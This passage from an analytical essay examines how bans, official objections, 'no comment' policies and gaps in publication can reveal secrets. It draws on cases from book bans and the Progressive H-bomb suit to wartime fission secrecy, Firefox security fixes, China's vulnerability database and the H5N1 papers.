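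Other evidence also suggests that most book bans attract little notice. *Book Bans in Political Context* (2024), using sales figures and records of online activity, found that bans had little effect on national or state levels of interest in books. In a 2023 Education Week survey of school library staff, including 994 librarians, most respondents said that students' interest in a book stayed the same after someone challenged it. These findings are consistent with the 12 percent rise, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also found no measurable effect for most titles. Interest in these books was mostly low to begin with, and only a few of the bans were conspicuous enough to raise it.

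People may not want forbidden information even when it is free. In an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, Chen and Yang (2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) gave some students 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship and left the others under ordinary censorship. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information.

Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some of the students with the tools to visit blocked Western news sites. These students read more, and the increase lasted after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, beliefs and intentions changed substantially, but they passed on little of what they learned to others. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained open access to the internet, because demand was low and little information spread between people.

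The experiment is good evidence that a ban alone does not make information attractive. It is also some of the best evidence that pointing people to information matters, because the tools had little effect until someone directed the students to particular sites. Yang drew a similar lesson for opponents of censorship when he told the American Economic Association (2019), "We need to tell people where to look." A safety office has the opposite aim, so it should worry about accidentally telling people where to look.

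### Small communities

National attention is a poor measure of harm if only a small group could act on the information. A diving company once sued the owners of a popular scuba forum over users' allegations that its equipment was unsafe. The users said that contaminated air from the company had killed one diver and sickened ten others, and that the company had then changed its name. The lawsuit did not become national news, but word of it and of the name change spread widely among divers. Divers were the company's customers, so a national scandal could hardly have done much more damage.

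The same reasoning applies to dangerous research. Suppose that one in 100,000 members of the public has the skill to use a certain method, compared with one in ten specialists in the field. A scandal that reaches 420,000 members of the public then reaches about four people who could use the method, while an argument on a mailing list of 400 specialists reaches 40. If malice is equally rare in both groups, the argument reaches about ten times as many people who would misuse the method. However, specialists may already know about the method, and they generally learn less from a label than a novice would. Attention among specialists is most worrying when the dispute alerts them to something they could use but had not thought of using.

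Secrecy can keep most of the public unaware of information while failing to keep it from a smaller group. Jansen and Martin compare partial censorship to an onion, with detailed knowledge at the centre and less in each layer outwards. Their example is Echelon, an electronic spying system that the United States ran with four allies. Activists in Britain uncovered information about it in the 1970s and 1980s, and the New Zealand investigator Nicky Hager published a book on it in 1996. Most of the public remained unaware of Echelon until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, although any foreign government could have bought the book during the 17 years in between.

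Attention to "Roko's basilisk" spread to the public from the small community of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known that it could exist but had not helped to create it. If the argument were right, reading it would put the reader at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, rebuked Roko in public, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for about five years. He did not think the argument worked, but he feared that someone might find a version that did, and he saw nothing to gain from looking for one.

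All three causes of the Streisand effect were present. The quarrel was entertaining, and critics of the forum thought the ban was high-handed. Yudkowsky had also spent years thinking about such machines, so his alarm suggested to many members that the idea was important. People discussed the post on other sites, where he could not delete anything, and in 2014 the online magazine *Slate* presented it to a general audience. The post became one of the best-known things to come out of the forum.

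Nobody knows how many people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had ignored it, but few forum posts from 2010 reached that many readers. Since the argument has few defenders, the main harms were distress to some readers and embarrassment to the forum. If the post had contained a working method for causing harm, the ban might have done far more damage.

### From readers to adversaries

Studies of general readers cannot show how adversaries respond to suppression. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared average borrowing across 38 states, which is sensible for studying readers but could never detect one extra reader with bad intentions. For dangerous research, that one reader may be all that matters, so the lack of an average effect for 443 of the banned titles is only mildly reassuring. A 12 percent rise in readers would also do little harm if none of the new ones could use what they read.

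The students in Beijing had little interest in foreign news, whereas an adversary is by definition looking for a way to do harm and may keep looking for years. We can therefore infer almost nothing about adversaries from the students' weak demand. Bans and warnings may also affect adversaries in ways they don't affect library users. A terrorist group might take a warning as a sign of what its enemy fears, as al-Zawahiri did, or suspect a trap.

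Like the students, adversaries may not always know where to look. The Beijing experiment makes al-Zawahiri's account of the warnings somewhat more believable, because it shows that directing people to a source can have a lasting effect when access alone does not. But Chen and Yang encouraged their students for four months, and a single news story about a withheld paper would give an adversary much less encouragement.

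## How official reactions confirm a secret

Readers of a technical claim about a weapon usually can't tell whether it is right, whereas anyone who downloaded the photograph of Barbra Streisand's house could see what it showed. Open sources contain many such claims, some correct and some mistaken, and an adversary who believes a mistaken one may waste years on it. An authority that knows the answer can reveal it by objecting to one claim and ignoring the rest.

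### How much an objection reveals

Suppose readers think that a rumour has a 20 percent chance of being true. They also believe, from experience, that a certain official objects to 90 percent of true rumours and 10 percent of false ones. Of 100 such rumours, 20 are true and 80 are false. The official objects to 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones, so a rumour that draws an objection has an 18 in 26 chance of being true, or about 69 percent. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

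P(true | objection) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

Silence is also informative. The official ignores 2 true rumours and 72 false ones, so a rumour that draws no objection has less than a 3 percent chance of being true. An adversary who watches the official's reactions to all 100 rumours can discard 74 of them and miss only two true ones.

An official reaction that takes a lot of effort is stronger evidence that a rumour is true than one that takes little, because officials are less likely to make that effort over a false claim. Suppose a rumour has a 20 percent chance of being true, and officials would go to court over half of true rumours but only 1 percent of false ones. A lawsuit would then raise the chance that the rumour is true to about 93 percent.

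### Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule

American law gives the government unusually broad grounds for objecting to claims about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most other information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is "born secret", or classified from conception, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The government has applied this rule even to people who never worked for it and used only public sources.

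The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the Department of Energy's director of classification decides otherwise. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, and the department must then publish a notice. The notice need not give details, but attentive readers can still infer from it that somebody outside the government has found something worth protecting.

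An objection suggests that the information is correct, even though the rule is broad enough to cover mistaken bomb designs too. The department may classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk", and a design that doesn't work seldom would. An objection is stronger evidence when officials already have the right answer to compare the information with, as they did in the best-known dispute under the Act. The Federation of American Scientists describes that dispute as concerning previously classified information and not a new invention.

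### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1978 Sam Day, an editor at *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, debated an official of the Department of Energy. Lueders's *The H-Bomb Case Revisited* recounts that the official agreed over a beer afterwards to let Day tour the country's nuclear weapons factories. Day arranged for Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, to take the tour. Morland wanted to find the central idea behind the hydrogen bomb because he thought its secrecy gave officials a pretext for keeping the public ignorant about nuclear weapons. He visited plants, read unclassified literature and, with the department's permission, interviewed government scientists.

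Day sent the finished article to the department on 27 February 1979 with a letter asking it to verify the technical accuracy, which is the confirmation an adversary would want. The judge in the case, Warren (1979), describes what happened next in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Two senior officials reviewed the article and concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors, told them this and asked them not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary met them and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear.

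The editors refused, and on 7 March their lawyer said they would publish unless a court stopped them. The government sued on 8 March. Warren issued a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, after proposing that five mediators try to settle the dispute. He believed no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

The government had serious reasons for suing. It argued that the article contained a core of unpublished information, and that even public facts can become dangerous when someone puts the right ones together. The secretaries of state and defence swore that publication would help more countries to acquire hydrogen bombs. Warren accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Twenty-six years after the United States first exploded a hydrogen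 bomb, only five countries had one. He also recalled that a French team in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic idea about nuclear reactions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

His main argument was that if he wrongly stopped the article, someone could correct the mistake later, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. This is a reasonable argument for delay if an injunction actually keeps the information out of circulation.

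The injunction did not keep similar information out of circulation for long. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. In late April and early May a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter wrote articles about the bomb using material he said he had found on library shelves. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the bomb's key principles in an 18-page letter to another senator. On 15 September the government went to court to stop a student newspaper from printing Hansen's letter, and the next day *The Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed it in full.

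On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop the case, and a spokesman gave the publication of Hansen's letter as the reason. Knoll, the magazine's editor, wrote in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that he thought the government expected to lose its appeal and took a face-saving way out before the judges could rule on the Act. Both explanations could be true. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine printed Morland's article in its November issue.

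### Whether the suit revealed more than the article

Knoll maintained that the article contained no real secrets, and his account of the case supports a stronger charge, that the government disclosed more by suing than Morland did by writing. Part of this charge is clearly right. Before March 1979, a foreign scientist would have had little reason to trust a freelance writer with a limited scientific background. By the end of that month, the scientist could read a sworn statement by Hans Bethe, one of the country's most eminent physicists, that the manuscript described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons. Judge Warren added in a published ruling that it was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything yet published.

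With its suit, the government also gave outsiders their first official guide to which of the many published ideas mattered. According to Knoll, it identified three "secret concepts" in the article, later admitted that two were already public, and said that Morland had got the third wrong. The court record also contained more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had mentioned at least one of the three. The claim about the three concepts comes from a partisan, but the government had the most to lose from such an admission. Knoll also claims that officials had declassified similar secrets by mistake and left the documents in a public library. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, separately report that the government had acknowledged such mistakes, and that some Justice Department lawyers thought this would spoil any prosecution.

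The suit may also have disclosed more technical content, though this is less clear. To prove that the article was dangerous, the government had to explain why in sealed court papers, and its lawyers said that some of these papers were more sensitive than the article. Energy officials suspected that Hansen's letter drew on the papers because they saw "significant language similarities." If they were right, the suit led the government to write down secrets more sensitive than those in the article, and a newspaper then published them in Hansen's letter.

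Nobody seems to have proved this. Babcock and O'Toole report that the writers insisted they had used only public information, and that the magazine's lawyers denied breaking the court's order. Morland and the editors never had access to the sealed papers. Similar wording can also come from shared sources, which was the explanation the *Sentinel*'s managing editor gave when officials noticed that his reporter had repeated some of Morland's mistakes.

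Readers certainly learned more from the suit than from the article about which information to trust, but they may have learned nothing more about how the weapon works. The suit also kept the article out of print for over six months, and official confirmation is of limited use to people who cannot read what was confirmed. Once the article and Hansen's letter appeared, readers had both the text and the government's testimony that much of it was right, which is why a government that objects in public and then fails to stop publication is worse off than if it had kept quiet.

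### The "no comment" policy

The Department of Energy now tells its staff not to comment in most such cases. The policy dates from 1986, according to the department's newsletter *From the Director's Office* (2005). Under the current regulation, a person with access to Restricted Data or related nuclear secrets "must not confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy" of such information in the open literature. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a comment on such information can do greater damage by "confirming its location, classified nature, or technical accuracy". Confirming the location shortens an adversary's search, confirming the classified nature shows that the information is valuable, and confirming the accuracy has the effect described in the Bayesian example.

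A leak does not automatically declassify anything. If the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, though, a senior official will consider declassifying the information.

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let someone without clearance find classified information or confirm that it is secret or accurate. Reading a public document does not count. Staff may collect public documents on a subject such as nuclear weapons, but they must not limit the collection to documents that contain classified information, because the selection would flag every item. Their notes on a public document must not show which parts are secret or correct. The bulletin also warns that cleaning a computer on which someone has read a leaked document may draw attention to the document.

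The department may tell someone who submits a document for review what the review found, but staff must not tell anyone else that a review is taking place. The bulletin restrains individual employees far more than it restrains the government. It would still have allowed officials to answer Day's letter, and it would not have prevented the lawsuit.

The policy's legal basis may need regular renewal. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the whole regulation to expire in July 2031 unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule in July after critical comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal was still pending.

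### What silence costs

If officials cannot comment on accuracy, errors stay in circulation. In 1999 a congressional committee published a report on Chinese espionage with a drawing of an American warhead. Sam Cohen, a retired weapons designer, called the report a gross violation of security, and a congressman told the House that the energy secretary had leaked the drawing. But Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999) found that the drawing had come from a magazine, which had got its information from an environmental group. It seemed to add little to Morland's 1979 article in *The Progressive*, and it repeated at least one of his errors.

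Officials might be happy to leave a false design in public if it misleads an adversary, but this one also misled members of Congress about how much the country had lost. Current staff stayed silent, but people who had left did comment. Cohen said that a competent scientist could work back from the drawing to the real design. Allen Thomson, a former CIA scientist, replied that the drawing left out crucial features. An adversary probably learned less from their disagreement than it would have from a single official objection.

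Denying false claims and refusing to discuss true ones reveals even more than objecting to the true ones. Suppose the official in the earlier example denies 90 percent of false rumours and answers "no comment" to everything else. Of 100 rumours, 20 of them true, the official denies 72, which readers can be sure are false, and answers "no comment" to the 20 true ones and only 8 false ones.

| How the official responds | Chance that a rumour is true after the response |
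|---|---|
| Objects to 90% of true rumours and 10% of false ones | 69% after an objection |
| Denies 90% of false rumours and refuses to comment on the rest | 71% after a refusal |
| Refuses to comment on any rumour | 20%, as before |

A refusal to comment gives readers evidence about whether a claim is true unless officials refuse equally often for true and false claims. The regulation does not quite require this, because it covers only information that is secret or that staff suspect is secret, and an employee may be sure that a foolish rumour is not secret. To address this, the 2014 bulletin warns that selective use of "no comment" can confirm a secret, and recommends giving an answer such as "We do not comment on this type of information" to every question on certain subjects, including where weapons are stored.

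For this to work, officials have to choose the subjects in advance and make them broad enough to include harmless questions, which then also go unanswered. The bulletin also allows exceptions for safety, public health and the environment. These are hard to object to, since people living near a weapons plant need to know whether a report of contamination is true. But if the department denies nine false reports of contamination and refuses to discuss the tenth, both the neighbours and an adversary will conclude that the tenth is true.

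## What missing information reveals

An institution that never comments on a secret can still reveal it by leaving a gap where information used to appear. If physicists publish papers on a subject every month and then stop, readers can tell that something has changed.

### What makes a gap readable

A gap is informative only to someone who knows what would normally have filled it. Suppose papers on a subject appear independently of one another, at an average rate of r a month. The chance that t months pass without a paper is then e^(−rt). If the average is two papers a month, the chance of three empty months is about 1 in 400 (e^−6 ≈ 0.0025). If the average is one paper every six months, the chance is about 61% (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61), so an observer could infer little from the gap.

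This calculation accounts for chance but not for innocent causes, such as a war, a loss of funding or a change of fashion. Knowing the authors helps to rule these out. If a dozen people who built their careers on a subject all stop writing about it in the same year, a change of fashion is an unlikely explanation. Innocent causes are also easier to rule out when the subject is narrow. If all physics papers become rarer during a war, physicists are probably busy with other work. But someone is probably holding papers back if those on a single reaction disappear while work on neighbouring subjects is still published as before.

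### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, but leading British physicists were unimpressed. News of the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep work on fission secret.

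At about this time Szilard drew his own inference from someone else's secrecy. As he remembered it, a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram from Paris by mistake and found the words "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard concluded that Frédéric Joliot's group was working on fission. He was right about the group, but the telegram was poor evidence. Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about.

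In February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised a cable if they agreed to. By mid-March the groups in Paris and at Columbia in New York had both found that fission releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. The Paris group published its result, while the Columbia group asked its journal to hold its papers. Szilard's friends won over several British physicists, the editor of *Physical Review* and a rival laboratory in Washington. On 31 March they proposed to Joliot that physicists keep submitting papers, to establish who had discovered what, but that journals delay printing them.

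Joliot refused, partly because an American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already announced the French discovery. His group's next paper appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld a paper of his own on reactors, and a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep back a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for reactors. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is a strong argument for withholding, but it has to be weighed against anything the absence of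 papers revealed.

By June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, that Breit sent doubtful papers to a small committee and told the editors its decisions. The voluntary arrangement worked, and *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers only in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 letters and articles, including two from 1941 on the discovery of plutonium.

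Eighteen is a small number to account for years of silence. Smyth also attributes the silence to so many physicists moving into war work that the committee soon had almost nothing to review.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, reports that Flerov had looked through recent American, British and German physics journals and found no reference to fission. Flerov inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. He urged Stalin to act and complained that the official responsible for science had ignored his earlier letters.

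The gap was unusually easy for him to interpret. Fission was a narrow subject that journals had covered heavily in 1939, and he knew who should have been writing about it. His own discovery may have given him another clue. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that the discovery appeared in *Physical Review* and should have interested hundreds of nuclear physicists, but drew no public response.

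Flerov was right about the Americans and the British, but the same reasoning could easily have misled him. Soviet physicists had also stopped most of their work on fission after the German invasion of June 1941, because the army needed them for other things. An American who read Soviet journals in early 1942 and reasoned as Flerov did would have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not yet exist. Germany was keeping its fission research secret too, but it decided during the war not to go ahead with a bomb, so even when a gap in publication is due to secrecy, it may not show how far the work has got.

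Flerov's letter probably did little to start the Soviet project, because Soviet spies had already supplied better information. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts that a secret British report reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. The report concluded that a bomb was feasible and estimated how long one would take to build. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted the source. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that he suspected a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive project that would fail.

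Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German work. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, also attributes the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports. In Pais's paraphrase, Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb in the 1940s, thought that Flerov's letter "may have played some role". According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. The letter is therefore good evidence that a specialist can detect a secret programme from missing papers, but it does little to show that the missing papers gave Stalin the idea.

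The silence could still have helped Moscow check its spies' reports. Beria feared that the British had planted the reports, and faking the simultaneous silence of so many physicists would have been hard. None of these accounts mentions anyone in Moscow comparing the two.

### The 1943 request to American editors

Newspapers also said less about atomic research. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017) traces the change in the *New York Times*. The phrase "uranium atom" disappeared from the newspaper after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and, apart from one article reviewing the year, did not return until 1944. In the same period the newspaper mentioned a horse called Atom Smasher five times and real atom smashers four times.

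Some people complained about the silence in print. In August 1941 the *Times* reported that John J. O'Neill, president of the National Association of Science Writers, had protested that no scientist dared to discuss his work on uranium. In *The Last Secret*, a thriller published in early 1944, a physicist recalls this protest while explaining the new explosive to the hero. Albert Leffingwell, the advertising man who wrote it, had apparently learned from O'Neill's complaint that there was uranium research worth hiding.

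On 28 June 1943, Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every American radio station. He asked them not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission or the military use of radioactive materials and certain equipment. His request also covered polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium.

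Some of these names were decoys. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, discusses them in a passage of his memoirs reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). He gives "yttrium" as an example, though the note listed ytterbium, so he may have confused the two. Groves had not wanted to send any list, because it "automatically pointed out to the press that the government was interested," but he agreed and later called it a wise and essential step.

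The decoys can't have hidden much. A reader who knew nothing else would have had nine materials to investigate instead of one, but the same note named atomic energy and fission outright, and newspapers had been printing stories about uranium since 1939. At best, the decoys made it harder to tell which materials the project was using. The note reached thousands of newsrooms, so its safety depended mostly on the discretion of its recipients.

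Editors broke the rules fairly often. In September 1944 Groves's staff compiled a list of 77 violations. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks an article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944 as the worst. Its author, John Raper, had come across Los Alamos, the project's secret laboratory, while on holiday in New Mexico. He named the site and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and repeated local rumours of huge explosions. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the reporter was in his sixties. The Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from following up the story. Wellerstein sees no sign that Germany or Japan did much with the article, if they noticed it, and attributes the project's secrecy partly to luck.

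Groves also understood that complete silence could attract attention. He allowed newspapers near the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford to print social notes about employees, because local readers would have noticed if such large sites never appeared in the news. He tried to keep Los Alamos out of the press altogether, which was easier because it was much more remote.

### The "Deadline" affair

The best-known investigation under these rules concerned a short story. In August 1943 John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, began sending the writer Cleve Cartmill technical ideas for a story about an atomic bomb. The story, "Deadline", appeared in the March 1944 issue. In it, an agent of the "Seilla" must destroy a bomb built by the "Sixa". The names are "Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards.

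On 8 March an army counter-intelligence officer visited Campbell, who lectured him on the long public history of atomic energy. Other agents read the addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him about the story. Boing Boing (2008), drawing on an account by the writer Robert Silverberg, notes that Cartmill's address in Manhattan Beach, California, added to the alarm because the bomb project was called the Manhattan Project. The investigators found that the information was public, but an officer at Oak Ridge decided that collecting it in one place and discussing steps the project was taking in secret was still a serious problem. Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censorship rules.

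According to a retelling reposted on 1000Kitap, Campbell told his interrogators that stopping the stories about atomic power would be worse, because if Germans were reading *Astounding*, a sudden end to them might look suspicious. In the same retelling, Wernher von Braun, the leading German rocket engineer, arranged to receive the magazine throughout the war.

The evidence that Campbell made this argument is thin. The New York Review of Science Fiction recounts his interview in detail without mentioning the argument, and notes that no record of his reply to the letter survives. In another popular story, Campbell worked out the existence of Los Alamos from his subscribers there. A contributor to the forum thread *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* reports that this story is missing from both main accounts based on released government files.

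Whoever first argued that stopping the stories would reveal something had a reasonable point in principle, but probably exaggerated the danger. A magazine that prints a few atomic stories a year can go many months without one by chance, so its readers would have had much weaker evidence than Flerov did. *Astounding* printed no more stories of atomic war for the next year, and there is no sign that anyone in Germany drew a conclusion from their absence.

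### Restricted bug reports in Firefox

Software developers can reveal secrets in a similar way when they restrict some records in an otherwise open system. The Firefox web browser is open source, so anyone can read each change to its code, often well before users receive it in a new release. The developers restricted access to reports of security flaws, but they usually linked each change to the report behind it. An outsider who followed a link and found the report closed could conclude that the change fixed a security flaw, and could then study the change to work out what the flaw was.

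In 2011 computer scientists found that, during the development of Firefox 3, an attacker could have identified security fixes immediately for 260 out of 300 days by checking which bug reports were closed to the public. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, had responded by making its descriptions of changes less informative. The researchers then trained a machine-learning program to look for security fixes using other details, such as who had written each change. An attacker who used the program to pick up to two changes a day to examine would have added five months to the total time that users were exposed over an eight-month period.

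The program did not have to be very precise to be useful. Like the adversary in the search model, an attacker can benefit from examining many harmless changes to find one that reveals a flaw they can still exploit against users. The researchers doubted that hiding further details would solve the problem, and recommended keeping security fixes secret until they were ready for release.

Mozilla's later instructions are meant to make security fixes look ordinary. Developers must not mention security in the description of a change, and they hold back the tests for a fix until at least four weeks after users have received it, because a test can show an attacker how to trigger the flaw. They also leave out the detailed explanation that Mozilla encourages for other changes. These precautions are sensible, but a change with a short description and no test may stand out if most changes have a detailed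 explanation and a test.

### Delays in China's vulnerability database

An adversary can also look for entries that arrive late. China and the United States each run a public database of software vulnerabilities. The security company Recorded Future compared how quickly they listed 17,940 vulnerabilities between September 2015 and September 2017. It found that the Chinese database took 13 days on average and the American one took 33.

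Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, released in November 2017, identified 268 exceptions, vulnerabilities that the American database had listed within six days and the Chinese database only after more than 28. An office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, runs the Chinese database. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably delaying entries while it considered using the flaws in its own operations. In one case the Chinese database took 57 days to list a Microsoft Office flaw, which a suspected Chinese hacking group was using during that time.

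The statistics are weaker than they look. About 43 percent of the 268 vulnerabilities were rated highly severe, compared with a third of all vulnerabilities. But Recorded Future had selected cases that the American database listed quickly, and that database prioritizes severe flaws. The sample would therefore have contained a disproportionate share of severe flaws even if the Chinese delays had been random.

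The company also studied 32 vulnerabilities that malicious software linked to Chinese groups had exploited. The American database was first to list 31 of them (97 percent), although the Chinese one was first for 43 percent of vulnerabilities overall. Yet the Chinese database had listed 30 of the 32 within six days of their disclosure, so most were hardly delayed. The American database was also first to list 11 of 13 vulnerabilities (85 percent) used by a group linked to the American National Security Agency. If the two sets did not really differ, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five. The American database may just be quick to list flaws that any hackers find useful.

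Comparisons between flaws announced on the same day are more convincing, because they rule out some explanations based on the software maker or the date. When Cisco announced several flaws in April 2017, the Chinese database listed the least severe after 42 days and the others after 148. Recorded Future found the same pattern in batches from Microsoft and Linux, but three batches chosen from among the exceptions cannot establish a general rule.

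Later changes to the data strengthened the company's case. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* (2018) reports that by February somebody had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 vulnerabilities, moving them back by 57 days on average, which hid the delays. The same had happened to 72 of 75 newer cases that fitted the pattern. The company checked a sample of ordinary entries and found no changes.

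The new dates are strong evidence of an attempt to hide the delays, because routine corrections are unlikely to have changed almost exactly these entries. Recorded Future calls the changes a tacit confirmation that the ministry was screening flaws for use. That is plausible, but officials might also have changed the dates because a foreign company had embarrassed them by showing how slow they were. Neither the delays nor the changes prove that the ministry used any particular flaw.

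Changing the dates also failed to hide which entries had been late. Anyone with a copy of the old database could compare it with the new one and list the delayed vulnerabilities.

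## Late review of dangerous biology papers

Officials guarding nuclear research knew early on that some of it had to be kept secret. Biologists publish most of their work, and in the best-known disputes nobody raised a public alarm until the research was finished. Flagging research at that stage reveals more than flagging it at the start would have.

A flag on a finished paper reveals more than a flag on a proposal, because it shows that the experiment worked and that a written method exists. Suppose a funder flags 50 proposals in a year, and 5 of them would produce something dangerous. An adversary who steals the list has a one in ten chance of picking a dangerous project, and still has to do the experiment to find out. More people also know about a finished paper, including the journal's editors and referees and sometimes a conference audience. The researchers want credit for their work,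 so they are likely to object publicly. A funder can ask for changes to a planned experiment, but after the experiment is done, the only decision left is who can see the result.

### The H5N1 dispute

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them. That year, two groups with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led the group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin and Tokyo.

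Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. In *Science versus Spin*, Sandman (2012), a consultant who had advised government agencies on how to talk about influenza, collected Fouchier's public statements from the following months. Sandman found that the conference newspaper quoted Fouchier as calling the result "very bad news, indeed". *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* reported the talk within two weeks.

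In October the American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both groups' unpublished papers. On 20 December the government announced, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Members of the board later called this an "unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The recommendation was not binding.

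On 20 January 2012 Fouchier and 38 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on the most disputed experiments. Eleven days later the board's members explained their reasons in *Science*. They had been unanimous. They rated the potential risk of public harm as unusually high and compared biologists' position with that of physicists in the 1940s.

The World Health Organization then held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, where 22 participants read the full and the redacted papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction would not work for these two papers. Public health laboratories in many countries needed the details, and nobody had a way to send them out quickly while keeping them confidential. According to the meeting's report, knowledgeable scientists could also easily work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The participants preferred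 full publication, after a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

At the end of March the advisory board looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its decision, under what Sandman calls considerable pressure. One paper was out by early June, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June, some months late because of the review. The public also learned from the review which two papers a panel of experts considered most dangerous, and both then appeared with their methods. The dispute between *The Progressive* and the American government had much the same result in 1979.

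### Attention from the authors and attention from the review

Fouchier attracted attention independently of the review. Reports of his September talk appeared before the government consulted the board. In late November, during the review but a month before its recommendation, he told a reporter from *Science* that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His institution then announced on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although nobody had tested the virus in people.

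After 20 December, journalists began reporting on the review itself. In January, an ABC News headline, "Researchers Pause Work on Bird Flu That Could Kill Hundreds of Millions", combined news of the moratorium with the kind of claim Fouchier had been making since September. Weekly counts of news stories or internet searches could show how much attention rose after the board's recommendation, but not how much of the rise was due to the review rather than to the earlier claims, which the review gave journalists a reason to repeat. Sandman's record consists of quotations, so it cannot show how many people read them.

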